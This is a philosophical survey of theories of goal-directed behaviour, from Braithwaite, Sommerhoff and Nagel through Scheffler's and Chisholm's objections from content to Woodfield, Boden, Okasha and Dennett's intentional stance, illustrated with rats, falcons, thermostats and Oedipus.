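Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, set out his account in a presidential address, *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and again in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He starts with an ordinary causal chain, in which an animal's initial state and the conditions around it determine what happens next. For a given initial state and result, he uses the term *variancy* for the collection of all sets of conditions in which the chain would lead to that result. The behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member.

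Suppose a maze has three passages to the food, and each may be open or blocked, which makes eight possible arrangements. A rat that tries another passage whenever it finds one blocked will reach the food in seven of them. A rat with a fixed habit of taking the first passage will reach it in four. When all three passages are open, both rats may run down the first one, and nobody could tell them apart by watching, because they differ in what they would have done if that passage had been blocked.

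The example also shows that we can't simply count the cases in which a rat reaches the food. The habitual rat scores four although it does the same thing each time, because the other two passages make no difference to it. If we count only the different routes by which each rat would reach the food, the flexible rat scores three and the habitual rat one.

Braithwaite thought that plasticity explains why talk of goals is useful. Someone who has watched the flexible rat cope with blocked passages can predict that it will reach the food tomorrow, without knowing which passages will be open or anything about its brain. But an observer who measures the wrong thing can miss plasticity. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the automatic counters in Skinner's boxes recorded each press of the lever but not how the animal made it, even though the animal might use different paws at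 different times.

Braithwaite's observer learns the variancy from cases in which the animal succeeded. But a falcon over an empty field is hunting too, and a machine that always overshoots its target may never have succeeded. The obvious fix is to ask what the falcon would do if prey appeared. Tugby compares this with attempts to define properties such as fragility. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, so we can't define fragility just by saying that a fragile thing would break when dropped. Adding "unless something interferes" helps only if we can say what counts as interference without referring to fragility. Similarly, a falcon with an injured wing might not reach a mouse in front of it, and it is hard to list everything that could stop the falcon without mentioning its goal.

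### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

The habitual rat's success doesn't depend on adjusting what it does. Sommerhoff, a theoretical biologist, made such adjustment the centre of his definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). A gun that turns to match a target at 10, 20 or 30 degrees adjusts in this way, unlike a gun bolted in place at 20.

| Target | Turning gun | Result | Fixed gun | Result |
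|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | hit | 20° | miss |
| 20° | 20° | hit | 20° | hit |
| 30° | 30° | hit | 20° | miss |

If the target is at 20 degrees, both guns point the same way and hit it, so a film of that shot would not show which gun was which. Three target positions and three gun positions make nine combinations, and the turning gun produces exactly the three that hit.

In Sommerhoff's terms, the gun's position is *directively correlated* with the target's position, with respect to a hit, when:

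- some earlier state of affairs, such as the target's course, could have been different within a certain range;
- had it been different, both the target's later position and the gun's position would have been different;
- the resulting pairs of positions would all have led to a hit, and mismatched pairs would not.

The last condition excludes a gun that sprays so much shot that it hits in all nine combinations, since turning it would then achieve nothing. Sommerhoff calls the earlier state the *coenetic variable*, from the Greek for "common", because it is a common cause of what the target does and what the gun does. This explains how an action can suit a situation that does not exist yet. The snake's strike is too quick for feedback to correct, but it is still directly correlated with the frog, because the frog's position just before the strike influences both where the frog will be and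 where the snake's head goes.

However, the definition covers much more than behaviour. Some hares grow a white coat in winter. The season brings both the snow and the white coat, and the hare is concealed only when its coat matches the ground (white on snow, brown on bare ground). Most people would call concealment the coat's function, not a goal of the coat or of the hare in growing it. Two logs floating side by side also seem to meet the definition, since the water raises and lowers them together and so keeps them level with each other.

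Sommerhoff added a requirement to exclude results that follow from simple physical laws. Nagel adopted it as "orthogonality", and Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the requirement "somewhat obscure".

### Nagel's variables

Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave his analysis in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it in two lectures in 1977. He thought an account of goals based on intentions could not cover a tadpole's development into a frog, since nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire in any useful sense. The biologist Ernst Mayr had instead proposed that a goal-directed process is one guided by an evolved program. Nagel replied that a knee jerk follows a program but has no goal, and that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program. Okasha finds the second reply weak, because we may learn little about what makes a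 process goal-directed from how we recognise it.

Nagel's own analysis describes a system by a few variables. A system is goal-directed, roughly, if:

1. some combinations of the variables' values keep it in a certain state, or on the way to it;
2. a change in one variable would end this if the others stayed as they were;
3. the others change in a way that offsets the first change, within limits;
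4. at any one moment, any value of one variable is compatible with any value of the others, again within limits.

His standard example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In a simplified version of the physiology, the muscles release water into the blood and the kidneys remove it. Let *D* be the water that the animal drinks minus what it sweats out, *M* what the muscles release and *K* what the kidneys remove, all in the same units per hour. The blood stays as it is when

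*D* + *M* = *K*

for example when 1 + 1 = 2. If the animal now drinks more and *D* rises to 3, the blood will gain 2 units an hour unless something else changes. The body can restore the balance by raising *K* to 4, or by raising *K* to 3 and lowering *M* to 0.

The fourth condition concerns the moment of drinking, when *K* may still be 2, or may be 0 in an animal with kidney failure. No law of nature connects what the animal has just drunk with what its kidneys are doing at that instant. The kidneys adjust afterwards because of how the body is organised.

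None of this requires the animal to feel thirsty or to represent its blood. Goal-directedness in this sense also comes in degrees, since one system may cope with larger disturbances than another. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, divide goal-directedness into at least two partly independent components, which suggests that a system could be very persistent without being very plastic.

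Human beings fit the pattern less well than kidneys do. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then change their minds, or give up when a first attempt fails. A man who gets up to make tea, finds no milk and sits down again has shown little plasticity or persistence, but he still had a purpose in getting up.

### The marble and the pendulum

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, and does so again if pushed away. A pendulum in a gusty room likewise keeps returning to its resting position. Both are plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks they have goals. A feedback theorist can exclude the marble because it has no sensor, but definitions based on plasticity and persistence were designed to ignore mechanism. Nagel admitted that without a further condition his term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and be superfluous.

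His independence condition seems to give the right answer. The force that pulls a pendulum back towards the bottom of its arc is

*F* = *mg* sin *θ*

where *m* is the mass of the bob, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* the angle of the string from the vertical. For a bob of one kilogram, this is about 1.7 newtons at 10 degrees and 4.9 newtons at 30 degrees. The bob cannot be at 30 degrees and have a restoring force of 1.7 newtons. So the displacement and the force that corrects it are not independent, whereas an animal can have too much water in its blood while its kidneys do nothing.

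But a good regulator also ties its correction to the disturbance. A heater that gives more warmth the colder the room gets connects the two as firmly as gravity does, so the condition, taken literally, excludes it. When the philosopher Andrew Woodfield made this criticism, Nagel replied that the connection comes from how someone has assembled the parts, and that no law of nature requires it. A Watt governor, for example, controls a steam engine with rotating arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

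Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, answers that one can dismantle the bowl too. If someone slices off its sides, pushing the marble away no longer produces a force that brings it back. The laws of nature alone did not guarantee the marble's return either, since it also depended on the bowl's shape. Nagel would need to explain why assembling a governor differs in principle from shaping a bowl, and it is hard to do so without mentioning what the governor is for.

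The condition also depends on which laws we know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel accepted this dependence as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, and recalled that people once thought smoke rose in order to reach its natural place. His attitude is reasonable as a guide to how scientists should classify things at a given time. It is much less satisfactory as an account of what a goal is, because it implies that a rat could lose its goals through a discovery in physics, even if nothing about the rat had changed.

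Bedau considers other ways to exclude the pendulum. Requiring at least two independent variables does not exclude it, because a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature meets that condition. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces also fails, because both gravity and magnetism pull back a steel bob with a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of blood water, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond separately to the blood. Requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and correction does not help either, because the pendulum still has no goal when Bedau adds balloons, generators and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

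These examples make it very doubtful that any description of outward behaviour, however elaborate, will exclude the marble. Bedau thinks the same is true of definitions that specify an internal structure, such as a feedback loop, but he argues in detail only against behavioural definitions. None of his pendulums senses its own position and releases stored energy to correct it, so a feedback theorist need not yet accept his conclusion.

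### Value and powers

Bedau thinks the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no one any good. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance contains something like a marble in a bowl. This marble moves just as the first one does, but it helps the animal stay upright, so it is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau offers benefit only as a necessary condition, and adds that someone's belief in a benefit may be enough to meet it. He doesn't require the beneficiary to feel anything, since water is good for a plant.

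This explains well why the marble has acquired a function, but it explains goals less well. A smoker who searches the house for a cigarette has a goal even if he knows the cigarette will do him no good. Bedau could count relief from craving as a benefit, but then achieving almost any goal would bring some benefit simply because the agent wanted it.

Others have stopped trying to explain goals in terms of something else. In *Teleology*, Tugby argues that many cases of goal-directedness rest on real and irreducible powers. This avoids the problem of the injured falcon, because the falcon can keep a power it currently can't use. But not every power can involve a goal. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) objected to an earlier version of the idea, on which every causal power is directed at its effects. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it doesn't strive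 to do so, and it can't do so better or worse. A defender of powers therefore still has to say which ones are goal-directed. If they are the ones that show themselves in plastic and persistent behaviour, the account faces the marble objection again.

### Guidance from outside

The American biologist Daniel McShea takes plasticity and persistence from Sommerhoff and Nagel but is much less worried about the marble. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argues that in everything that seems goal-directed, an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. He later called such structures *fields* and developed the theory with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock.

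Their theory is easiest to see in a bacterium that swims towards food. Sugar spreading from a source makes a gradient, with more sugar nearer the source. The bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the sugar is increasing. On average this takes it towards the source. The theory explains its plasticity by the fact that it can start anywhere in the gradient, and its persistence by the fact that it is usually still in the gradient after a current sweeps it aside. The noise around a ship guides a homing torpedo in the same way.

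In *Elusive but everywhere*, McShea and Babcock extend the theory to falling rocks, which are guided by a gravitational field. This is the sort of case that Nagel worked to exclude. In a paper in *Ratio*, they defend including such cases by arguing that the usual divisions between living and nonliving things, or between mechanism and teleology, need revision. Nagel objected that a concept that covers nearly everything is useless. One possible answer is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) holds that plastic and persistent behaviour arises when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by its field. A bacterium tumbles in random directions, whereas a rock in free fall hardly wanders, so the theory could assign the rock a much lower degree of goal-directedness.

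But the field alone does not determine where the bacterium goes. A bacterium without working receptors drifts about in the same gradient, and a substance that attracts one species may repel another. McShea and Babcock's approach allows for this. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a beetle that walks away from a dung pile wherever it starts, and grants that the beetle's visual system, nerves and motor controls are "undeniably necessary". But if both the field and the mechanism are necessary, it is not obvious why we should look to the field to identify the goal. For example, a rat may turn left for food and right for water in the same maze.

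One of the theory's own examples suggests a similar doubt. *Field goals* (2022) says that a sunflower head following the sun across the sky would stop moving without the sun's rays, because it would have no direction. But young sunflowers swing back to the east during the night, when there are no rays to follow. In 2016 Hagop Atamian and colleagues reported that plants moved indoors under a fixed lamp kept swinging from side to side for several days. An internal clock evidently guides some of the movement. A field theorist can reply that the sun set the clock, or that the clock's chemical signals are a field that directs the cells of the stem. Giving the first reply means conceding that a plant can contain its own guidance. The second extends "external" to include things inside the plant, which may be harmless, since cells in an embryo also follow chemical gradients inside the embryo.

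The same issue arises with human wants, to which McShea tentatively extends his account. No field spreads out from next year's holiday to guide someone saving up for it. If the field is instead a state of her brain that directs her smaller decisions, that state has to direct them towards a holiday that does not exist yet, which makes it look very much like a representation.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that an agent's goals, and the standards by which it can fail, lie in the organisation of its own movements and perceptions. They apply this to a well-known infant mistake. A baby finds a toy at place A several times, watches someone hide it at place B, and then reaches for A again. They explain this as a breakdown of coordination among the baby's own goals and habits of action. A field theory has more difficulty explaining the mistake, because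 the toy is now at B and nothing around the baby favours reaching for A.

### Which stable result is the goal?

A heater that keeps a room at a steady temperature also keeps the air in a sealed bottle there at a steady pressure. If we define purpose by what would happen under different conditions, we can tell which of these results is the goal in the same way as Powers's test does, by disturbing one of them alone and seeing whether the system resists.

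Larry Wright applied this method to freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He said experiments with artificial lights show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, whereas the function of the movement is to secure a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is probably escape from predators, but he agrees that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function.

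The method works less well when one result leads to the next. If a movement brings about *g*, and *g* always brings about *c*, then whenever the animal compensates for a disturbance in reaching *g*, it also compensates for it in reaching *c*. Okasha notes that calling one link in such a chain "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and he thinks the same is probably true of goals.

An experimenter can sometimes break the chain, but we may not learn what we hoped to. Suppose she drags a stuffed mouse across the field and the falcon chases it as hard as it would chase a live one. By Wright's reasoning about the plankton, the falcon's goal is to catch small, brown, moving things, and food is only what usually follows. That may be right about falcons, but a hungry man will also reach for a convincing wax apple, even though he is not trying to get something that looks like an apple.

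## The objection that goals have content

A hungry man reaches for a wax apple because he takes it for a real one. No description of his arm, the bowl and the wax will include what he takes the apple for, yet we need to mention this to explain why he reaches. From the 1950s on, several philosophers argued that definitions of purpose fail if they mention only behaviour and physiology, because they leave out the goal's content, or what the goal is a goal *of*. Behaviourists had good replies to some of their arguments and weaker replies to others.

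### The empty mousehole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler published *Thoughts on Teleology* in 1959. One of his targets was the claim by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour. Scheffler describes a cat crouching at a mousehole that happens to be empty. His argument, now known as the *missing-goal problem*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The cat is waiting for a mouse.
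2. There is no mouse, so no mouse sends the cat signals, and none will end its wait.
3. Therefore, waiting for a mouse cannot consist in being guided by an actual mouse, or in behaving in a way that ends with one.

Tugby considers this kind of failure the most serious problem for definitions like Nagel's. Okasha mentions a similar case, a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. In *Teleology* (1976), the British philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected to Braithwaite's account with the example of a fish struggling in a net, according to a review by Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983). Braithwaite counts the sets of conditions in which behaviour reaches its goal, but if the net is strong enough, there may be no conditions in which the fish escapes.

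A behaviourist can answer much of this by appealing to dispositions, as with the falcon over an empty field. A cat can be disposed to pounce on a mouse even if no mouse comes. A control theorist can add that a thermostat can have a reference value that the room never reaches, and Skinner can say that the cat waits because waiting at holes has caught mice before. Scheffler's argument therefore defeats the appeal to "signals from the goal" and Russell's identification of the purpose with whatever result ends the behaviour, but it does not defeat every behavioural definition.

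But dispositions don't separate an animal's goal from other things that would trigger the same behaviour. The cat would also pounce on a clockwork toy, just as the falcon would chase a stuffed mouse. If the cat is waiting for whatever would make it pounce, it can never pounce by mistake. Considering only favourable conditions, such as good light, does not help, because a well-made toy will fool an alert cat even then. The obvious reason for excluding the toy is that it isn't what the cat is after, but this assumes the goal that the dispositions were supposed to define.

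### One run, many results

Scheffler also raised the *multiple-goal problem*. For the rat in the maze, we can put it like this:

1. When the rat runs to the food, the same run takes it to the corner of the maze, ends its hunger and pleases the experimenter.
2. The rat persists until all of these results occur, and with practice it brings them all about more quickly.
3. The rat is not running in order to please the experimenter.
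4. So a result can end the rat's efforts, and shape what it learns, without being its goal.

The behaviourist has a much better reply here, because an experimenter can separate the results of the rat's behaviour, as in Powers's test. She can move the food to the other arm and see whether the rat comes to follow it or keeps returning to the old corner. She can install an automatic feeder and leave, so that the rat's behaviour no longer pleases anyone. She can offer something that tastes like food but does not relieve hunger. Later experimenters made the food itself unwanted after training. The rat's behaviour seemed related in the same way to every result only because we considered a single arrangement of the maze.

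This works as long as the results can occur separately. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), an Indiana University dissertation, considers seven objections to Tolman's definition of purpose by persistence and docility, which the philosopher Stephen Pepper shared. With some refinements, the definition survives six. The seventh concerns results that always occur together because of the laws of nature. An agent may have only one of them as its goal, but it will persist until both occur, and what it learns about getting one will also help it get the other. The dissertation proposes a major change to Tolman's view to deal with this.

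Suppose a man stays up to see the full moon. The moon is full when it and the sun are on opposite sides of the earth, and no experimenter can arrange one without the other. The man may not know this. A behaviourist can still try to tell which of the two is his goal from how he would check whether he had succeeded, since he would look out of the window, whereas an astronomer might consult a table. That test is sensible, but it shows what the man treats as evidence that the moon is full, so it already concerns his beliefs.

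### Marrying Jocasta

In Greek legend, an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He believes that the king and queen of Corinth are his parents, so he leaves Corinth. He comes to Thebes and marries its widowed queen, Jocasta, who is his real mother. The argument from description uses his case:

1. Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta.
2. He did not mean to marry his mother.
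3. Jocasta is his mother, so everything he did that led to marrying the one led equally to marrying the other.
4. So what he meant to do depends on more than how his behaviour was related to the marriage. It also depends on how he represented the woman he was marrying.

An experimenter can separate the food from the corner by moving one of them, but she cannot separate Jocasta from Oedipus's mother, because they are the same person. The example also shows that calling a goal a state of affairs is not precise enough for human beings. There was only one marriage, and Oedipus intended it as a marriage to Jocasta, not as a marriage to his mother, because that is how he represented it.

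Oedipus would have called off the wedding if a messenger had told him the truth, so his behaviour would differ from that of a man who meant to marry his mother. Defenders of behavioural definitions can point to this difference, and it is how we usually find out what someone intends. But they would have difficulty describing it without mentioning what Oedipus would come to believe. The messenger's words would have no effect if Oedipus didn't know the language or took the man for a liar. A letter, a birthmark or a nurse's confession might work just as well. These have little in common physically. We group them together because each would convince him that Jocasta was his mother, and we would find more examples by asking what else would convince him.

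So counterfactual tests give us good evidence about Oedipus's goal, but we need to know the content of his beliefs to choose the tests. The argument from description therefore still holds, at least for people.

### How finely can a goal be specified?

The objection may not apply to simpler creatures. Young salmon learn the smell of the stream they hatched in and later follow it home. In the 1970s the zoologist Arthur Hasler and his colleagues exposed young coho salmon to traces of a synthetic chemical, morpholine, and later added it to a stream. Many of the grown fish swam up that stream. One could say that they were looking for their native stream and made a mistake, or that they were looking for the smell and found it.

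There may be no fact about whether a salmon is seeking its native stream or the smell, because it has no way of thinking about the stream apart from the smell. Likewise, it makes little sense to ask whether the rat wants the food as food or as pellets that the laboratory bought.

This is a reasonable view of salmon, and it means that a behavioural definition need not settle every distinction we can draw in words. The definition must still account for the content that goals do have. The salmon was seeking its stream, the smell, or something less definite that covers both, but it was not seeking to help Hasler's research. Nor does this view help with Oedipus, who could say exactly which marriage he wanted and which he dreaded.

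### Chisholm's thesis

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), looked for what such cases have in common. He started from Franz Brentano, who had claimed in the nineteenth century that mental phenomena are directed at objects which need not exist, and that nothing merely physical is like this. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm restated the claim as one about sentences, so that nobody would have to believe in a special kind of non-existent object. A simple sentence is *intentional*, in his sense, if it has at least one of three marks:

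- It uses a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits it, or that nothing does. An example is "Diogenes looked for an honest man."
- It contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. An example is "James believes there are tigers in India."
- Putting in another name for the same thing can turn it from true to false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

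"The cat is waiting for a mouse" resembles the sentence about Diogenes, and "Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta" resembles the one about Eisenhower.

Chisholm holds that we never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological, but that to describe belief, desire and the like, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we need nowhere else. We can replace the claim that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12 with a description of which keys produce which printed slip. Instead of saying that a hunter takes something to be a deer, we could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence has none of the marks of an intentional sentence, but only because it uses a psychological term invented to avoid them.

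*Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* distinguishes two claims. The first, stronger claim is that all psychological sentences are intentional and no others are. The second is that no intentional psychological sentence is equivalent to a non-intentional one. Only the second matters for definitions of purpose, and it could be true even if some sentences about bombs or cash registers have the marks of intentionality.

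Chisholm shows where the most promising attempts at translation go wrong, though he does not prove that a translation is impossible. In one attempt, the bell is a sign of food for Pavlov's dog, supposedly because it affects the dog as food would. But any two stimuli have some effect in common, so if one shared effect were enough, everything would be a sign of everything else. If the bell had to have all the effects of food, the dog would have to try to eat the bell. If it had to have effects that only food can have, only food could be a sign of food.

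The psychologist Charles Osgood gave a more careful definition, close to Hull's theory, in which a sign evokes part of the behaviour that its object evokes, because the subject has met the two together. Chisholm replied that he had never seen the President of the United States, so by this definition no announcement could signify to him that the President was about to arrive. Hull's theory has the same problem when the goal is a summit that nobody has reached.

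Chisholm thought that expectation offered the best hope of a translation. Suppose that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its absence would disrupt. We might explain "fulfil" by reinforcement and "disrupt" by surprise. Jones, for example, expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. He may meet her but fail to recognise her, and then nothing is fulfilled, so we have to add that he *takes* the woman to be his aunt. He may meet her there while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her, so we have to add what he believes about where he is. He may pass through quickly without noticing anyone, so we add that he is *looking for* her. Even then, something he wants more may distract him, so we have to mention his other desires. Each addition uses a notion that the definition was supposed to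 replace.

Chisholm allows that the simple expectancies of animals and infants may be definable in terms of reinforcement and frustration, and that someone might one day define belief in terms of these. This concedes a lot to researchers who mainly study rats.

### The circle of belief and desire

The difficulty with Jones's aunt is general, because desires and beliefs produce behaviour together. Suppose a man throws a bucket of liquid on a small fire. He presumably wants to put the fire out if he believes the liquid is water, and to make it bigger if he believes it is paraffin. The same behaviour fits many pairs of belief and desire, so we can't infer either from it without knowing the other.

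Braithwaite had tried to define belief by action in 1946. As Chisholm reports it, someone believes a proposition if he will act in a way that tends to satisfy his "springs of action" when the proposition is true but not when it is false. Chisholm imagines people who want to survive a trip over Niagara Falls and correctly believe that the water at the bottom is deep. They go over, but this does not tend to satisfy their wish. The definition also relies on their wish to survive, which a behaviourist would have to define without mentioning belief.

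Such a circle need not stop us from finding out what people want. Physicists measure forces and masses together, and an observer who watches the man with the bucket for a week, and sees him ring the fire brigade, can rule out most of the pairs of belief and desire. The 1980 dissertation follows Tolman in treating a belief as a *means-end readiness*, a disposition to pursue or prefer certain means when pursuing certain ends. But this helps only if we can already say what ends the agent is pursuing. One could instead define beliefs and desires together, by their causes and effects on one another and on behaviour. That is more ambitious than identifying a goal by persistence or docility, because it requires inner states from the start, and it would still have to explain why one of those states is about fire.

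### What a feeling would add

None of these arguments has a premise about consciousness. Suppose the cat at the empty mousehole feels a tense craving. The feeling doesn't make it a craving for a mouse, since the cat might feel the same while waiting for cream. To say what the cat craves, we have to give the craving content, which is what was missing to begin with. Scheffler's problem also arises for a heat-seeking missile that turns towards a decoy flare, although nobody supposes the missile feels anything.

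The objection from content could be entirely right even if purpose does not require conscious desire. Brentano held that all mental phenomena are conscious, which makes this easy to overlook, but Chisholm's arguments do not use that claim. James still believes while he is asleep that there are tigers in India. Richard Taylor, in his exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener, required beliefs and desires for purpose, but did not require anyone to be aware of them.

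### What the goal requires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor attacked behaviourism on different grounds in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He argued that an explanation by purpose cites what the goal requires. An animal turns left because it has to turn left to reach its prey. This claim has content because we can work out what catching the prey requires before we see what the animal does. Taylor contrasted such explanations with the principle of inertia, by which an undisturbed body keeps moving in the same direction. Inertia favours no particular destination, whereas an explanation by purpose treats movement towards the goal as normal, so only a failure to head there needs a special explanation.

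Woodfield objected that a pendulum fits Taylor's scheme. When it hangs to the right of its lowest point, moving left is required for it to come to rest there, and it moves left. Taylor could answer that gravity explains the motion without any mention of rest, because he took claims about purpose to be claims about a system's most basic laws. But then, if physiologists explained each of the rat's turns by nerve impulses alone, the rat would never have had a purpose, which is as strange as Russell's similar remark about rivers.

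Taylor's account is more persuasive about human action, where he thought the agent's own view of the situation matters. Oedipus would have done better to stay in Corinth to avoid marrying his mother, but he left because, as he saw the situation, he had to leave to avoid it. A law that mentioned only what his real situation required would wrongly predict that he would stay.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, gives a similar formula for animals. An animal has escape from leopards as its goal if, roughly, it performs an act whenever it *registers* that the act would get it away from a leopard. An animal can register something false, so the formula covers mistakes, which Taylor's basic formula leaves out. Bennett says the claim would be defeated if someone discovered that the same episodes all fall under a generalisation that doesn't mention escape, for example that the animal climbs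 the nearest tree whenever it hears a certain growl. This is a much better test than Taylor's, because an animal can still have the goal even if nerves cause its every movement, as long as the episodes have nothing simpler in common.

Okasha describes a case in which a simpler explanation was apparently better. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and will take a long detour around an obstacle, even when they lose sight of the prey. They seem to inspect the ground first and plan a route, but experiments suggested that a spider decides which way to move at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Okasha concludes that it would be a mistake to explain the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires.

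### A physical mechanism that resists translation

Many philosophers took Chisholm's thesis to mean that no physical system could have goals in the full sense. In *Intentionality and physical systems*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1970) distinguished the claim that we cannot reduce psychological language to physiological language from the claim that no physical account could adequately explain behaviour that we describe in psychological terms. She rejected the second claim and argued that physical systems of the right kind will show the features of intentionality.

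Boden developed this view in *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972), with computer programs as her main analogy. In a review, Kenneth Colby (1973), a psychiatrist who built computer models of thought, summarised her answer to the old puzzle of how a future goal can cause present behaviour. The system's concept or model of the goal-state directs its behaviour, which is the role James gave to an idea of the end. Boden even suggested McDougall's theory of the mind as a good one to simulate, although McDougall had regarded striving as more than mechanism. Colby thought the theory was too holistic for this.

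Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses. It stores a pattern of three crosses in a row, compares the board with it, and plays in the corner. An engineer can trace every step through the circuits without invoking a soul. But "it played in the corner to get three in a row" doesn't mean the same as any description of those circuits, because a machine with quite different circuits could do the same thing for the same reason. Now suppose a programmer has accidentally stored an L-shape as a winning pattern. The circuits still obey the laws of physics, but the stored pattern misrepresents what counts as winning. We can't describe that error without mentioning what the pattern is supposed to represent. This supports Boden's conclusion, as reported by Colby, that a mechanistic explanation can complement a purposive one but cannot replace it without losing explanatory power.

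This removes the suspicion that content must be non-physical, but it does not yet explain where content comes from. The program's pattern represents a row of crosses partly because a programmer put it there for that purpose. That explanation does not apply to the rat, because nobody programmed it.

### Woodfield's inner state

Woodfield's *Teleology* gives the fullest defence of the view that goal-directed behaviour needs an inner state that represents the goal. He first considered an account without inner states, on which a goal is something the animal pursues in a plastic way and that normally benefits it. His counterexample is a calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, but it is plainly what the calf is trying to do.

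He also rejected negative feedback as a definition. In his view, feedback explains how a system controls its behaviour to achieve a purpose, but not what it means to have one. His example is again the fish in the net, which thrashes about to get free even though sensory information does not guide all its movements. He allowed that thermostats may have no goals at all. Someone built the thermostat to keep the temperature steady, and we are inclined to credit the device with its maker's purpose.

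His own theory is the traditional one, with more detail. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues illustrate it with a man, Pedro, who takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. According to the full analysis:

1. Pedro wanted to cure his flu and believed that an antibiotic would help.
2. This desire and belief together started and sustained a desire to take an antibiotic.
3. That desire combined with a belief that the time was right.
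4. The combination produced an inner state that controlled the act of taking it.

Antibiotics do nothing against flu, so Wright's formula fails here as it did with the rain dance, but Pedro's false belief makes his purpose clear. The clause about control rules out accidents. If Pedro's wish to be well made him so nervous that he swallowed the pill by accident, he would not have taken it in order to get better.

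Taken strictly, this would mean that nothing without beliefs and desires has goals. Woodfield therefore distinguished a core concept of goal-directedness, which involves wanting, from a broader one that covers behaviour produced by inner states sufficiently like wanting. The broader concept could easily include a rat's run to the food. Nagel's objection about the tadpole still applies to it, but someone who distinguishes goals from functions may not want to count a tadpole's growth as goal-directed anyway.

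Woodfield's reviewers make a more serious complaint. They accept his analysis but think it does not go far enough, because desire and belief may be as puzzling as purpose. Later in the book, Woodfield suggests that to want something is to believe it good, but this does not help much. The reviewers note that smokers are a problem here too, since they can want to smoke without believing it good, so Woodfield has to give "good" a special meaning.

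Okasha keeps the central idea and drops most of the psychology. On his version, a system behaves in a goal-directed way if an inner state represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour, for instance because the system compares that state with its actual condition and acts on the difference. The representation need not be conscious. This definition only renames the problem unless someone can explain what makes an inner state represent food rather than the corner of the maze, which Daniel Dennett and several biologically minded philosophers later tried to do. Okasha is not sure that such states exist wherever biologists speak of goals. If they do not, he thinks we should stop treating goal-directed processes as a single natural kind. We might then be grouping rats, tadpoles and thermostats together only because they all remind us of someone with an aim.

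## Content without consciousness

Philosophers have two main explanations of why an inner state of the rat might represent food, and neither involves feeling. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has the goals we need to ascribe to it in order to predict its behaviour well. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea instead appeal to what inner states have done in the past for the animal or its ancestors.

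### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone who knew enough physics could predict what an alarm clock will do from its metal and its battery. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the *physical stance*. Most people instead assume that the clock will work as designed, and expect it to ring at the time set on the dial. This is the *design stance*, and it works well unless the clock is damaged.

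We usually take the *intentional stance* towards people and animals. We treat them as rational agents and work out what they ought to believe, given what they have had the chance to notice, and what they ought to want. We then predict that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. The rat in the maze has often found food at the end of the left arm, so it ought to believe there is food there. It has not eaten since yesterday, so it ought to want food. Without knowing anything about its nerves, we can therefore expect it to go left, and to look for another way if the passage is blocked.

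Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. The rat's goal is whatever it wants according to the most predictive interpretation. The box can be empty, since a rational agent can act on a false belief, and the rat need not feel anything.

Dennett uses the example of a lectern to consider the objection that the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires far too freely. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The stance then correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replies that this gives us no new power to predict, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

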